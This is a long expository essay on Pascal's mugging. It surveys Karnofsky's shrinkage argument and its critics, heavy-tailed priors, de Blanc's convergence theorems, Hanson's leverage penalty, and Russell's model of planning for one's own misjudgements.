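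Carl Shulman raised an objection that is harder to answer in the comments on Karnofsky's follow-up. According to experiments and government statistics, vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. Under a normal prior, only one charity in tens of thousands lies more than 4 standard deviations above the median, and only one in hundreds of billions lies more than 7 above it. A charity 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile would be about 128 standard deviations out, with a probability below 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰. Yet people eradicated smallpox and bred the crops of the Green Revolution. Someone who held a normal prior would have to dismiss both as hoaxes, because a hoax would always be more likely.

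Shulman extended this into what he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a good chance of a long and populous future, then some ways of preventing its extinction must do an enormous amount of good per dollar. A normal prior makes it almost certain that nothing does that much good. The prior therefore implies that humanity is almost certainly doomed, or at least has a limited future. Nobody should be able to learn this just by thinking about charities, so Shulman rejected the prior. He thought a lognormal prior had the same fault to a lesser degree.

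Kaas developed these objections into a long reply, funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. His example of a well-understood long shot was the search for large asteroids. By his rough figures, an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in a given century is about one in a million. If it would kill everyone, preventing it saves about 10,000 living people in expectation. The search cost roughly $100 million, or $10,000 per life, compared with about $1,000 per life for the best foreign aid. But the search also protected everyone who might live later. A donor would only need to value humanity's whole future at ten times the lives of everyone now alive to rank the search level with aid. To overturn this calculation, a prior would have to put very high probability on the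 future being worth little or the search achieving nothing.

To show how confidently a normal curve rules out a vast future that we can protect, he imagined a magic coin that always lands heads if such a future is possible and within our power to protect, and is fair if not. Forty heads in a row would favour the hypothesis by a factor of about a trillion. Most people would start to believe the hypothesis after a few dozen heads, so their prior for it must be far higher than a normal curve would allow.

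### Karnofsky's answer

In the comments on Kaas's post, Karnofsky said he had never claimed that priors rule out a high value. He agreed that shrinkage doesn't defeat the case for charities that work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He thought it defeated the case only for a charity that has no good argument for its own impact and relies on the size of the stakes.

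He also said that his critics had misread his prior, which describes how good an action is compared with the other actions available, not how many lives it saves. Suppose one action has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another has an even chance of saving one. The first looks better by a factor of about 10²⁰. That comparison is wrong if the 10⁻¹⁰ is too high, or if the second action has consequences that nobody counted. Helping one person can lead to help for others, and may have its own small chance of an enormous effect.

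Nick Beckstead defended Karnofsky along the same lines, arguing that if ordinary good deeds also shape the distant future, then a flourishing future doesn't require a few actions to be astronomically better than the rest, and the doomsday argument fails. He added that the prior should cover the good an action could be *expected* to do on the evidence available at the time. Citing smallpox is then a bit like citing a share that rose a hundredfold, which doesn't show that investors could have known in advance that it was underpriced.

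These replies work well against the doomsday argument but less well against Shulman's example of vaccination, where donors can see the difference in cost before they give. Uncounted side effects might narrow a gap of several hundredfold, but only a remarkable coincidence would shrink it to the few standard deviations that a normal prior allows. In any case, Karnofsky had conceded in 2011 that a normal prior for lives saved was unreasonable. He called his model an illustration of his views and said that nobody had offered a better one with different implications.

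Karnofsky also pointed out that evidence can overcome a tiny prior probability, as it does with the 54 coin tosses. If someone draws a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ and announces it, the listener will probably believe it at once. The announcement is strong evidence because an honest announcer would almost never name that number unless it had come up. A mugger can name any sum he likes, whether or not he can pay, so his claim is much weaker evidence.

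### A lognormal prior

Karnofsky said that his argument also works with a lognormal prior, which fits the history of charity much better. David Barry, a commenter, understood GiveWell to believe that the middle 95% of charities in a given field span about four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, so one standard deviation is a factor of ten. A charity 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile is then about 3.3 standard deviations above the median, and about one charity in 1,900 is at least that good.

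The formula now applies to logarithms, so the result has to be converted back. Kaas and another commenter, Guy Srinivasan, noticed that simply converting the shrunken logarithm back undervalues the charity, because rare large values raise the average of a lognormal quantity above its median. With Barry's spread, the median charity has a value of 1 but the average is about 14.

How much a large claim shrinks depends on the kind of error in the estimate. Suppose the estimate is typically out by a factor of ten in either direction, however large it is. The prior and the error then have equal spreads on the logarithmic scale, so shrinkage halves the logarithm, and the corrected value is about 3.8 × √*X*. A claim of a million is corrected to about 3,800, and a claim of 10¹⁸ to nearly four billion. The mugger can still overcome the correction by squaring the amount he promises.

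Karnofsky had in mind a different error, which also grows on the logarithmic scale. If its standard deviation on that scale equals the logarithm of the claim, the true value behind an estimate of a million could easily be 1 or 10¹². The corrected value then peaks at about 22, for claims of around 475, and falls back towards the prior average of 14 as claims grow further. His conclusion carries over only if the estimate is extraordinarily rough.

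### Which source has the heavier tail

Statisticians have long studied how to handle conflicts between a prior and an estimate. Hayashi (2020), in *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model*, notes that with a normal prior and a normal observation, the posterior mean is always a weighted average of the two, and the weights stay the same however far apart they are. According to *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021), de Finetti proposed resolving such conflicts with heavier-tailed distributions in 1961, Lindley gave a first analysis in 1968, and Dawid introduced a formal theory in 1973.

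The usual heavy-tailed alternative to the normal distribution is Student's *t*. It is also bell-shaped, but its tails fall as a power of the distance from the centre, and a parameter called the degrees of freedom sets how quickly. With 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, a value above 10 has a probability of about one in a thousand, compared with less than 10⁻²³ under a standard normal curve. Replacing one or both of the normal curves in Karnofsky's first example has a dramatic effect:

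| Prior | Error | Corrected value of an estimate of 10 | Corrected value of an estimate of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5 | 50 |
| Student *t* | Normal | 9.6 | 99.96 |
| Normal | Student *t* | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Student *t* | Student *t* | 5 | 50 |

If the prior is heavy-tailed and the error is normal, the estimate needs almost no correction. Under the prior, a few actions may be extraordinarily good, but an error of 10 is very unlikely under the error model, so the estimate must be roughly right. If the prior is normal and the error is heavy-tailed, the estimate should have almost no influence on the conclusion, and the more extreme it is, the less influence it should have.

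The last row has the same figures as the first, but the combined curve has a different shape. Two normal curves produce a single peak at 5, as if the truth were a compromise. Two Student curves produce one peak near 0 and another near 10, so the estimate is either about right or badly wrong. This fits the mugging better, because a mugger either has magical powers or doesn't. It also fits Yudkowsky's complaint that a compromise makes no sense when the two sources contradict each other so sharply.

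O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution*, reviewed fifty years of this research, which includes formal proofs that some sources lose all influence in the limit as a conflict grows. The proofs start with the simplest case, a single observation of a single quantity, which is also the mugger's case. O'Hagan and Pericchi stressed that the results didn't yet cover the complicated models that statisticians routinely use. Rejection also isn't always complete. *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (2022) shows that one widely used model is only "partially robust" to outliers.

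This theory also explains why Shulman thought that no evidence could move someone with a normal prior. Hoaxes and blunders happen, so the errors in any real report have heavier tails than a normal curve. If the donor allows for such errors but has a normal prior, she is in the third row of the table and dismisses smallpox eradication for the same reason she dismisses the mugger. A heavy-tailed prior avoids this, but if she also assumes the error will be small, she is in the second row and believes the mugger almost completely.

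### What happens as the promise grows without limit

The errors in that table stay constant as the estimate grows. Karnofsky assumed instead that a mugger's error grows with his claim, and this assumption matters more than the shape of the prior. In his follow-up, he conjectured that the conclusion would hold for most common distributions, based partly on a conversation with Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics of the first post. He said he hadn't proved the conjecture, but the main part can be proved in a few lines.

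Let the error be the claim *X* multiplied by a random quantity *Z*, whose distribution doesn't depend on *X* and has a bounded, continuous density *f*. If the true value is *v*, then *Z* must equal (*X* − *v*)/*X*, or 1 − *v*/*X*. The corrected value is therefore

(average of *v* × *f*(1 − *v*/*X*) over the prior) ÷ (average of *f*(1 − *v*/*X*) over the prior)

As *X* grows, *v*/*X* shrinks to zero for every fixed *v*, so *f*(1 − *v*/*X*) approaches the constant *f*(1). If *f*(1) is above zero, it cancels from the numerator and denominator, and the listener's estimate returns to the prior mean of *v*. This happens because a rough enough claim doesn't help the listener tell one modest value from another.

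Taking the limit inside the average is legitimate if the prior mean is finite, because the quantity being averaged on top never exceeds a fixed multiple of the size of *v*. If *v* can't be negative and its mean is infinite, the bottom still approaches *f*(1) but the top grows for ever, and so does the corrected value. With a normal error equal to the claim, the results for four priors are:

| Prior | Prior mean | Corrected value of a claim of 10,000 | Corrected value of a claim of 1,000,000 |
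|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Student *t*, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| At least 1, with the chance of exceeding *x* equal to *x*^(−1.5) | 3 | 3.01 | 3.00 |
| At least 1, with the chance of exceeding *x* equal to *x*^(−0.5) | infinite | about 206 | about 2,080 |

So Karnofsky didn't need a normal prior. The Student prior barely reduced an estimate of 100 when the error was 1, but it reduces the mugger's claim to almost nothing when the error is as large as the claim. The third prior, a power law with a tail heavy enough to allow for vaccines and smallpox eradication, protects against the mugger just as well. Only the last prior leaves someone vulnerable to the mugger. A prior with an infinite or undefined mean doesn't always have this effect, because equally heavy tails of gains and losses can offset each other. With a Cauchy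 prior, which is a Student *t* with 1 degree of freedom and has no mean, the corrected value settles at about 0.95.

Karnofsky proposed a test very close to this result. He thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises. His test agrees with this result for power laws, but the two can differ at the boundary. For example, a probability that falls like 1/(*X* ln *X*) passes his test even though the mean impact is infinite.

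The proof has two limitations that matter in practice. First, it requires *f*(1) to be above zero, which means there must be some chance that the claim is completely empty, and that chance must not shrink as the claim grows. An estimate that is always within a factor of ten or so doesn't meet this condition, even though its error in lives or days also grows in proportion to the claim. This is why the lognormal prior discussed earlier didn't rule out mugging, despite its finite mean. A mugger's unsupported word easily meets the condition. A scientist's calculation may not, in which case a larger answer should count for more.

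Second, the limit can be very high. Suppose Pascal uses the power law with a mean of 3 and thinks the standard deviation of the error is only a tenth of the claim. An empty claim would then be an error of 10 standard deviations, which he considers so unlikely that he accepts promises almost at face value up to about 10¹³. The corrected value peaks at just under 10¹⁴ and then falls. This protects him from infinitely large promises, but an adaptive mugger can succeed with a smaller one.

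A finite mean doesn't rule out honest long shots either. Kaas gave an example where the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars is at least 10 and follows the same power law. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The mean is 30, so a donor should expect a charity to save 30 lives if its claim has no support at all. But if she can narrow the field to 100 candidates, one of which saves 100,000 lives, she can expect to save 1,000 by picking one at random. To narrow it that far, she needs evidence that improves the odds by a factor of about 10,000. That isn't far-fetched, because most of the million charities aren't trying to save that many lives.

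The prior's finite mean still needs a justification. Karnofsky argued that any other prior has "major strange and problematic implications", such as paying muggers. Kaas replied that a probability should come from a model of the world and not from a wish to reach sensible decisions. The formal rule that worried Yudkowsky, which favours hypotheses with short descriptions, also gives some enormous payoffs far too much probability for the mean to be finite. One proposed justification is that few people can be in a position to decide the fate of vast numbers of others, so a claim to such influence would be less probable in proportion to the number of people affected.

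## Penalties that grow with the size of the promise

A complexity prior is the formal rule that favours short descriptions. Each extra bit (a one or a zero) in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its prior probability, so a 20-bit description lowers it by a factor of about a million. This penalty is large enough to offset some very large promises. *Pascal's Muggle* considers a stranger who offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives in return for five dollars. A full account of the universe he claims to come from, including its laws and his reasons for wanting the money, may well take more than 332 bits. If so, the prior probability of his story is below 2⁻³³², or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the expected value of his offer is less than one life. But he can overcome the penalty by promising to save a far larger number of lives, if that number is just as easy to describe.

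### Large numbers with short descriptions

To offset a promise of a googolplex of lives, the mugger's story would have to take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits to write down, yet seven words, "ten to the power of a googol", are enough to name the number. Donald Knuth's arrow notation describes much larger numbers in even less space:

- 3↑3 is ordinary exponentiation, 3³ = 27.
- 3↑↑3 repeats the exponentiation. It means 3↑(3↑3), which is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987.
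- 3↑↑↑3 repeats the previous operation. It means 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it.

A tower of just four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits. A few lines of code can define 3↑↑↑3 (often typed as 3^^^3), but no physical computer could finish calculating it.

Suppose each additional arrow adds 8 bits to the description of the mugger's story. Each arrow then divides the story's probability by 256 but multiplies the number of lives by a factor too large to write in ordinary notation, so the expected utility of his offer rises with every arrow.

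### Expected utilities that don't converge

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that a complexity prior causes trouble for every choice, not just whether to pay a mugger. In his model, an agent feeds a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back. The agent knows the results for a few inputs and considers every computable function that fits them. De Blanc assumes that some computable rule gives a positive lower bound on each function's probability. He also assumes that the size of utility is always at least that of some unbounded computable function, so utility has no limit. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of trying any new input is undefined.

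The proof has four steps:

1. Number all possible programs, and let *B*(*n*) be the largest result that any of the first *n* gives for the new input. No computable function stays above *B* for ever. If one did, someone could write a program that produced more than the function allowed for that program's own number.
2. For each record-setting program, construct a hypothesis that fits all the known results and gives the new input an outcome whose utility is at least *B*(*n*) in size.
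3. One divided by the probability of that hypothesis is at most some computable function of *n*. *B* therefore exceeds it infinitely often.
4. Each time this happens, the utility multiplied by the probability is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

A computable utility function therefore gives convergent expected utilities for all such choices only if it is bounded. De Blanc (2009) extended the argument in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* to agents that act repeatedly and choose between policies. If utility depends on what the agent perceives and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

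De Blanc's theorems also apply to the policy of refusing all muggers. They therefore imply that Pascal can't use expected utility to compare paying with refusing, or with anything else. They don't imply that he should hand over his wallet.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. Utility might depend on something other than perceptions, it might be uncomputable, or the agent might consider fewer hypotheses. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest option. The economist Robin Hanson proposed keeping utility unbounded but assigning a hypothesis a lower probability when more people are at stake.

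### Counting the people at stake

Hanson's proposal, the leverage penalty, rests on a limit to how many people can each hold power over many others. Suppose that in a village of 1,000 people, each person's fate depends on exactly one villager's choice. At most ten villagers can each decide the fates of 100 people, so a villager who knows nothing else should put the chance of having that much influence at no more than 1 in 100.

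*Pascal's Muggle* loosens the assumption by allowing that as many as ten people might share responsibility for an outcome, and that ten such outcomes might together settle a person's fate. Each person's fate then depends on at most 100 choices by others, so the average person has this kind of influence over at most 100 people. The proportion who influence *N* people or more can't exceed 100/*N*, whatever the size of the population.

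This is an instance of Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and its mean is *M*, the probability that it is at least *N* is at most *M*/*N*. This holds because values of at least *N* contribute at least *N* times their probability to the mean, and the other values can't reduce it. Karnofsky's argument needed a prior with a finite mean, and Hanson's counting gives a reason to expect one.

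If the probability of helping *N* people is *M*/*N*, the expected number helped is

(*M*/*N*) × *N* = *M*

The size of the promise cancels out, so the mugger gains nothing by raising it. Pascal's first formula in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue works in almost the same way. It failed when the boss announced more muggers because Pascal had applied it to each promise separately. If he had applied the limit to the total reward from all the muggers, the boss's announcement would have made no difference.

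Markov's inequality gives only an upper limit on the probability of saving *N* lives. If that probability were exactly 1/*N* for every *N* from 3↑↑↑3 upward, each possibility would add one life to the expected total, and the sum would still be infinite. *Pascal's Muggle* therefore combines the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty, which shrinks the terms quickly enough for the sum to converge. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to the combined prior because the prior violates one of the theorem's assumptions. Since the penalty grows with the payoff, some hypotheses with short descriptions have probabilities below any minimum that a computable rule could guarantee in advance.

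### How much evidence can change

Evidence can multiply a tiny prior probability by at most its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With a prior of *M*/*N* and a likelihood ratio of *L*, the expected number of lives saved is at most *L* × *M*.

The mugger's promise is evidence and has its own likelihood ratio. A liar can promise a googolplex of lives as easily as a hundred, so there is no reason for the ratio to grow with *N*. It may even be less than one. Suppose a being with vast powers has a one-in-a-million chance of asking a given stranger for his wallet, and an ordinary person has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of trying the same trick. The request then makes the story a hundred times less probable. Hiller and Hasan therefore count the request as evidence against the mugger.

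More impressive evidence does matter. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky, as in Yudkowsky's story, and the sight is a billion times more probable if he is telling the truth. The effect depends on the penalty. For the complexity prior, the table assumes that his story takes 400 bits, whichever number he names:

| Prior probability of a promise of *N* lives | Probability after the sky opens, for *N* = 10²⁰⁰ | Expected lives saved, for *N* = 10²⁰⁰ | Expected lives saved, for *N* = 10⁴⁰⁰ |
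|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity only, about 10⁻¹²⁰ | 10⁻¹¹¹ | 10⁸⁹ | 10²⁸⁹ |
| 1/*N* | 10⁻¹⁹¹ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| 1/*N*² | 10⁻³⁹¹ | 10⁻¹⁹¹ | 10⁻³⁹¹ |

Someone with the complexity prior would have paid the mugger before anything happened in the sky. With a penalty of 1/*N*, the offer is worth one life before that event and a billion lives after it, however many lives the mugger promises. With the steeper penalty of 1/*N*², the offer is worth less as the promise grows, and even evidence that favors the mugger's claim by a billion to one hardly matters.

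Stronger evidence could in principle overcome even the steeper penalty when *N* is 10²⁰⁰, but not when *N* is a googolplex. Yudkowsky's generous upper limit on the likelihood ratio of everything a person could see in a century is 10 to the power of 10²⁶. He assumes a million bits a second, each with an error rate of at least one in a trillion, but those figures give a limit of only about 10 to the power of 4 × 10¹⁶. Both limits are negligible next to a googolplex, so someone with the steeper penalty will never believe the mugger or pay him.

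The 1/*N* penalty has half of this problem. It lets the listener act on the evidence, but she must still be almost certain that the mugger is lying. *Pascal's Muggle* shows how strange this is with a second story, about a physicist who finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. Her colleague works out that the equations would let future people use dark energy to support a googolplex of lives. People alive today could prevent that future by destroying themselves, so if the equations are true, people today have influence over a googolplex of lives. The penalty makes such influence so improbable that he rejects the equations even though they fit the data.

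For stakes the size of the visible universe, the penalty is much less extreme. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that their future depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The leverage penalty gives a prior probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ to being one of those humans. Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, and a look around an ordinary room provides far more, as long as almost nobody else in the universe has the same experience. If one in a billion of those other lives included a convincing illusion of being on Earth, the evidence would count for only a billion to one. Yudkowsky accepts that simulations of the past could weaken the evidence this way, but he doesn't think the penalty itself gives a reason to believe in them.

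Honest long shots can therefore survive the penalty, so it meets the second demand on a correction better than Karnofsky's normal prior did. But Yudkowsky finds it suspicious that someone should pay the mugger five dollars while almost certain that it will do no good. His calculation for the case where the sky opens also leaves out the complexity penalty he later recommends. If a 400-bit story gets both penalties, the offer is worth about 10⁻¹¹¹ lives even after the sky opens, and the listener keeps her money. Stronger evidence may not help her much, because if she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that she is hallucinating a convincing display, no display can favor the story by much more than a billion to one.

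### Bystanders and solitary lives

If the penalty applied only to a person's own influence, a passer-by who overheard the mugger could believe him while the person he was talking to could not. This is odd, because both would have the same evidence.

Hanson's counting argument avoids this for a small crowd. If 100 people are in the street, at most 100 times as many people can witness such a choice as can make one, so a bystander's prior is at most 100 times the listener's. That difference has no practical effect when *N* is a googolplex.

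But suppose all *N* people whose lives are at stake are watching on a screen. Nearly everyone in that world is a viewer, so being one is not improbable, and a viewer can apply the complexity penalty alone. The viewers may be convinced and beg the listener to pay, while she refuses. She has seen the same evidence in the sky as they have, and differs only in knowing that she is the person being asked, which makes her one in a googolplex if the mugger is honest.

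The argument also has trouble with Bostrom's original case, where the mugger promises happy days to Pascal alone, so counting people gives no penalty. Counting days of life instead can save the argument, since only one of the 10¹⁸ days would be the day in the alley. But Pascal then has to treat today as a random draw from all the days he might live, which is harder to accept than treating himself as a random villager. And if the mugger offered a single day of unimaginably intense bliss, the extra value would come from the intensity, so counting days would give no penalty either.

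### Mennen's objections

If the sky did open, Yudkowsky would decide that his prior had been wrong, take the mugger's story seriously and hand over the five dollars. But he wouldn't do this if the mugger only asked him to *imagine* the sky opening. He admits that this is inconsistent and excuses it on the grounds that nobody has unlimited computing power, so real evidence can expose a mistake in a prior that a person couldn't have noticed earlier.

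Alex Mennen, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objected in 2017 that anyone who has thought through the imaginary case no longer has this excuse. Suppose a listener would put the chance that the mugger is honest at 1 in 1,000 if she saw the sky open, and puts the chance of seeing that at 10⁻¹². Her present probability that he is honest must then be at least 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻¹⁵. This is far above one in a googolplex, so she never accepted the leverage penalty.

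Mennen also proposed a test of what she believes, in which the mugger opens the sky and then mentions that if his story is true, some unrelated and unlikely claim is true as well. If a third party later offered her a cheap bet on that claim, she would probably be tempted, but someone who really held the leverage prior would ignore what the mugger had said. Yudkowsky might reply that probabilities must add up to 1, so most hypotheses have to be extremely improbable. Mennen answers that nobody can consider more than about 10 to the power of 10²⁶ hypotheses, so this requirement gives no reason to assign any of them a probability as low as one in a googolplex.

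This objection convincingly describes how people think, but it doesn't show that they are right to think that way. Hanson's argument could still be a reason for them to revise their judgement about the open sky.

Mennen also objects to the counting itself. Suppose there are *N* copies of Pascal who all reason alike. A powerful being approaches exactly one of them, offers no evidence, and kills all the others if he refuses to pay. Pascal is therefore in effect choosing a policy for all of them, and a policy of paying saves nearly *N* lives. Under this hypothesis it doesn't matter which copy he is, so he has no reason to divide by *N*.

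Critics replied that Pascal should also consider a world with *N* copies and no such being, where ordinary liars approach one copy in ten billion. That world is much more probable, and a policy of paying would cost *N*/10¹⁰ copies five dollars each in it. In a follow-up, *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen grants the point but adds a world with *N*² copies, of whom *N* meet honest beings who each control the fates of *N* others. The critics can respond with a world of *N*² copies and only liars, and Mennen with one of *N*³ copies. This can continue indefinitely, and the answer at any stage depends on which world was added last. Mennen compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds up to 0 or 1, and withdraws his earlier claim that someone who values every life equally ought to pay.

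The disagreement is about how to weigh worlds of different sizes. Suppose there is an even chance that the world contains one person or two, and everyone in it may bet on which. Someone who cares about total winnings should accept odds of up to two to one on the world with two people, because a correct bet there pays out twice. This weights each world in proportion to its population. If the expected population is infinite, the weights have no finite total, so the probabilities are undefined. Alternatively, Pascal could think of himself as a random person in whichever world is real. Average influence is then at most 100 in every finite world, so it is at most 100 overall, and the leverage penalty still holds. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, and Hanson's counting doesn't settle the question.

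### Was the prior chosen to get the right answer?

Hiller and Hasan's mugger accuses Pascal of inventing probability functions to protect his wallet, and the same charge applies to part of the reasoning in *Pascal's Muggle*. Yudkowsky says his probability must be about 1 in 3↑↑↑3 *because* he isn't paying, and because his expected utilities couldn't converge otherwise, but neither fact is evidence about whether the mugger is honest.

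The villagers' case gives a better defence, because nobody there is trying to avoid a mugger. The limit holds there because few people can each decide the fates of many. Pascal can rely on it if utility depends on the number of people or days affected and he is justified in regarding himself as a typical member of some finite population. Outside those conditions, such as when the mugger promises a single intensely blissful day, Pascal needs another reason to lower the probability in proportion to the promise, and the mugger's accusation is fair.

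### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan's own solution, which they call the "many muggers" argument, needs no special prior. It covers strange outcomes in general, including a rival's reward for refusing. They suggest that every strange outcome of paying is matched by an equally strange and equally probable outcome of refusing, so the two sets cancel. The mugger's trick is to draw attention to only one set. For example, if the mugger takes the wallet home, it might grow wings and land in his sink, but it is just as likely to land in Pascal's sink if Pascal keeps it.

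Such penalties don't require ignoring small probabilities in general. A car journey has a slight chance of making climate change worse and an even slighter chance of making it better, and the driver should count both because they are unequal. Pascal should also step back from someone who might knock him out. The chance that a blow lands in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny, but stepping back lowers all of those chances at once.

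The difficulty, as with the rival rewards of 10¹⁸ days, is that the two sets must balance almost exactly. Pascal may have no idea which set is more valuable, but that doesn't mean he knows they are equal. *Pascal's Muggle* objects that even if the probabilities of saving and losing 3↑↑↑3 lives started out equal, they would have to stay equal to an absurd number of decimal places after the mugger said he would save those lives.

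It also doesn't help that the mugger's request may count against his story. If paying made an astronomical reward slightly less likely, Pascal would have an overwhelming reason to refuse, and the same reasoning could stop him from giving his wallet to rescue a drowning child. His decision would still depend on the remote outcomes. With a leverage penalty, those outcomes no longer need to balance exactly. If each side is worth at most *M* in expectation, the difference between them is also at most *M*, and ordinary considerations can outweigh it when *M* is small.

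### Refusing as a policy

Zvi Mowshowitz, another LessWrong contributor, replied to both Yudkowsky and Mennen that Pascal can refuse without assigning the promise an absurdly low probability. Someone known to pay for unsupported promises gives every swindler a reason to make them. Pascal should therefore choose a rule by considering how other people would respond to it. If his rule were to give money to anyone who pointed a banana at him, many people would soon start doing so. On this view, the leverage penalty is a crude substitute for a good decision rule. Mowshowitz would refuse at first but pay after the sky opened, because staging that would cost a swindler more than five dollars.

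This rule gives sensible answers in both situations and explains why costly evidence deserves more attention than a bare promise, but it doesn't solve the problem for someone whose utility is unbounded. Attracting swindlers might cost Pascal everything he owns, but that loss is finite, and even a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving a googolplex of lives would outweigh it. To keep refusing, he has to assume that honest muggers add almost nothing to the policy's expected loss, an assumption that is itself a leverage penalty.

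## Planning in advance for one's own misjudgements

Mowshowitz recommended a policy of refusing because of how swindlers would respond to it. In Russell's sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Arnauld gives Pascal a different reason to decide in advance, which is that Pascal may misjudge the next mugger. The right plan can differ from the right act only if such a misjudgement is possible.

### A planner who never misjudges

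Suppose Pascal always works out the evidential probability correctly. Before leaving home, he lists the ways a mugger might look and decides whether he would pay in each case. If a mugger's appearance supports a probability *p* that he is honest, and he promises *u* happy days, then paying gains *p* × *u* − 1 units on average, because the wallet is worth 1. The expected utility of a whole plan is the sum of

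(probability of meeting a mugger who looks like this) × (*p* × *u* − 1)

over all the appearances for which the plan says to pay. Leaving out a case where *p* × *u* is above 1 lowers the total, and so does including one where it is below 1. The best plan therefore accepts exactly the offers that Pascal would have accepted without a plan. When Arnauld first urges him to think ahead, Pascal replies that this changes nothing, and for a perfect judge he is right.

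The argument assumes that Pascal updates by conditionalization, which means that his new probability for a claim is the one he previously gave it on the supposition that his new evidence was true. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, points out that this standard picture assumes an agent is certain to update on a piece of evidence if it is true and certain not to if it is false. In a dark alley, Pascal could be wrong about what he sees, or see it correctly and work out the wrong probability from it.

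### Two kinds of mugger

Russell's simplest model has two types of mugger, High and Low, and Pascal is equally likely to meet either. A High mugger's appearance supports a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ that he is honest, and a Low mugger's supports 10⁻²⁰. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so he is equally likely to estimate High or Low whichever type he meets. The mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and promises 1.5 days divided by that figure, so every offer looks to Pascal like an expected profit of 50%.

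Because the estimate has no connection with the mugger's type, the average evidential probability is the same after either estimate:

½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰ = 5.0005 × 10⁻¹⁷

(The manuscript prints 5.005, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Four situations can arise, all equally likely:

| Evidential probability | Pascal's estimate | Days promised | Real worth of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
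| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.00015 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 15,000 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 |

After a High estimate, the offer is worth about 0.75 on average, less than the wallet, but after a Low estimate it is worth about 7,500. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse if his estimate is High and pay if it is Low.

In the first row, the right plan leads to the wrong act. Pascal has judged the mugger correctly, the offer really is worth 1.5, and his evidence supports paying. He refuses because he planned to, and misses out on half a unit. But he can't plan to pay in the first row and refuse in the second, because he can't tell which one he is in. Refusing in the second row saves him almost a whole unit, so refusing after every High estimate gains him about a quarter of a unit on average.

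### Why the plan pays the less trustworthy mugger

Pascal finds it bizarre that he should turn down a mugger who seems relatively honest to him and pay one who seems especially dishonest. Arnauld explains that a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. In this model, a Low estimate is never too high, and half the time it is too low by a factor of 10,000.

The mugger sets his promise after hearing Pascal's estimate. He promises 10,000 times as many days after a Low estimate, although the average probability that he is honest hasn't changed. If he had instead fixed his promise at 3 × 10¹⁶ days before asking for an estimate, the offer would be worth 1.5 whatever Pascal said, and the best plan would treat both estimates alike. The mugger Pascal trusts less gets the wallet because he has promised more and Pascal's doubts about him are worthless as evidence.

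The result doesn't require Pascal's estimates to be completely unreliable. Suppose he identifies each type correctly 99% of the time. One in a hundred of the muggers he judges to be Low is really High, and that mugger's offer is worth 15,000. The average offer after a Low estimate is still worth about 151, a hundred times what it seems to be worth. But his High estimates are nearly always right, so he should accept those offers too. He should refuse after a High estimate only if he identifies the types correctly less than about two-thirds of the time.

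The discount in the original model is also small. A High estimate is too high by a factor of about two on average, so Pascal should still plan to pay Bostrom's mugger, whose offer seemed to be worth 100 units and is really worth 50. Arnauld replies that a stronger tendency to overestimate would justify a larger discount. For example, if only one mugger in a million is High but Pascal still estimates High half the time, an offer that seems to be worth 100 units after a High estimate is worth only about 0.01. How strong the tendency is in practice depends on how Pascal's errors are spread over orders of magnitude, which Russell's second model describes.

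But it is hard to see why someone who knew High muggers were so rare would keep estimating High half the time. Pascal makes a similar complaint about the original model.

### Correcting the estimate on the spot

If Pascal knows his estimates are unrelated to the truth, he says, he shouldn't adopt either of them. He should keep the probability he started with, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, no matter how the mugger looks. More generally, if he estimates *p*, and the average evidential probability behind such estimates is *q*, he should treat his estimate as evidence and adopt *q*.

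A mugger who hears *q* will promise about 3 × 10¹⁶ days, and the offer will be worth the 1.5 units it seems to be. Pascal should then plan to pay every time, so the plan again adds nothing. He is applying Smith and Winkler's remedy to his own judgement in the alley instead of beforehand.

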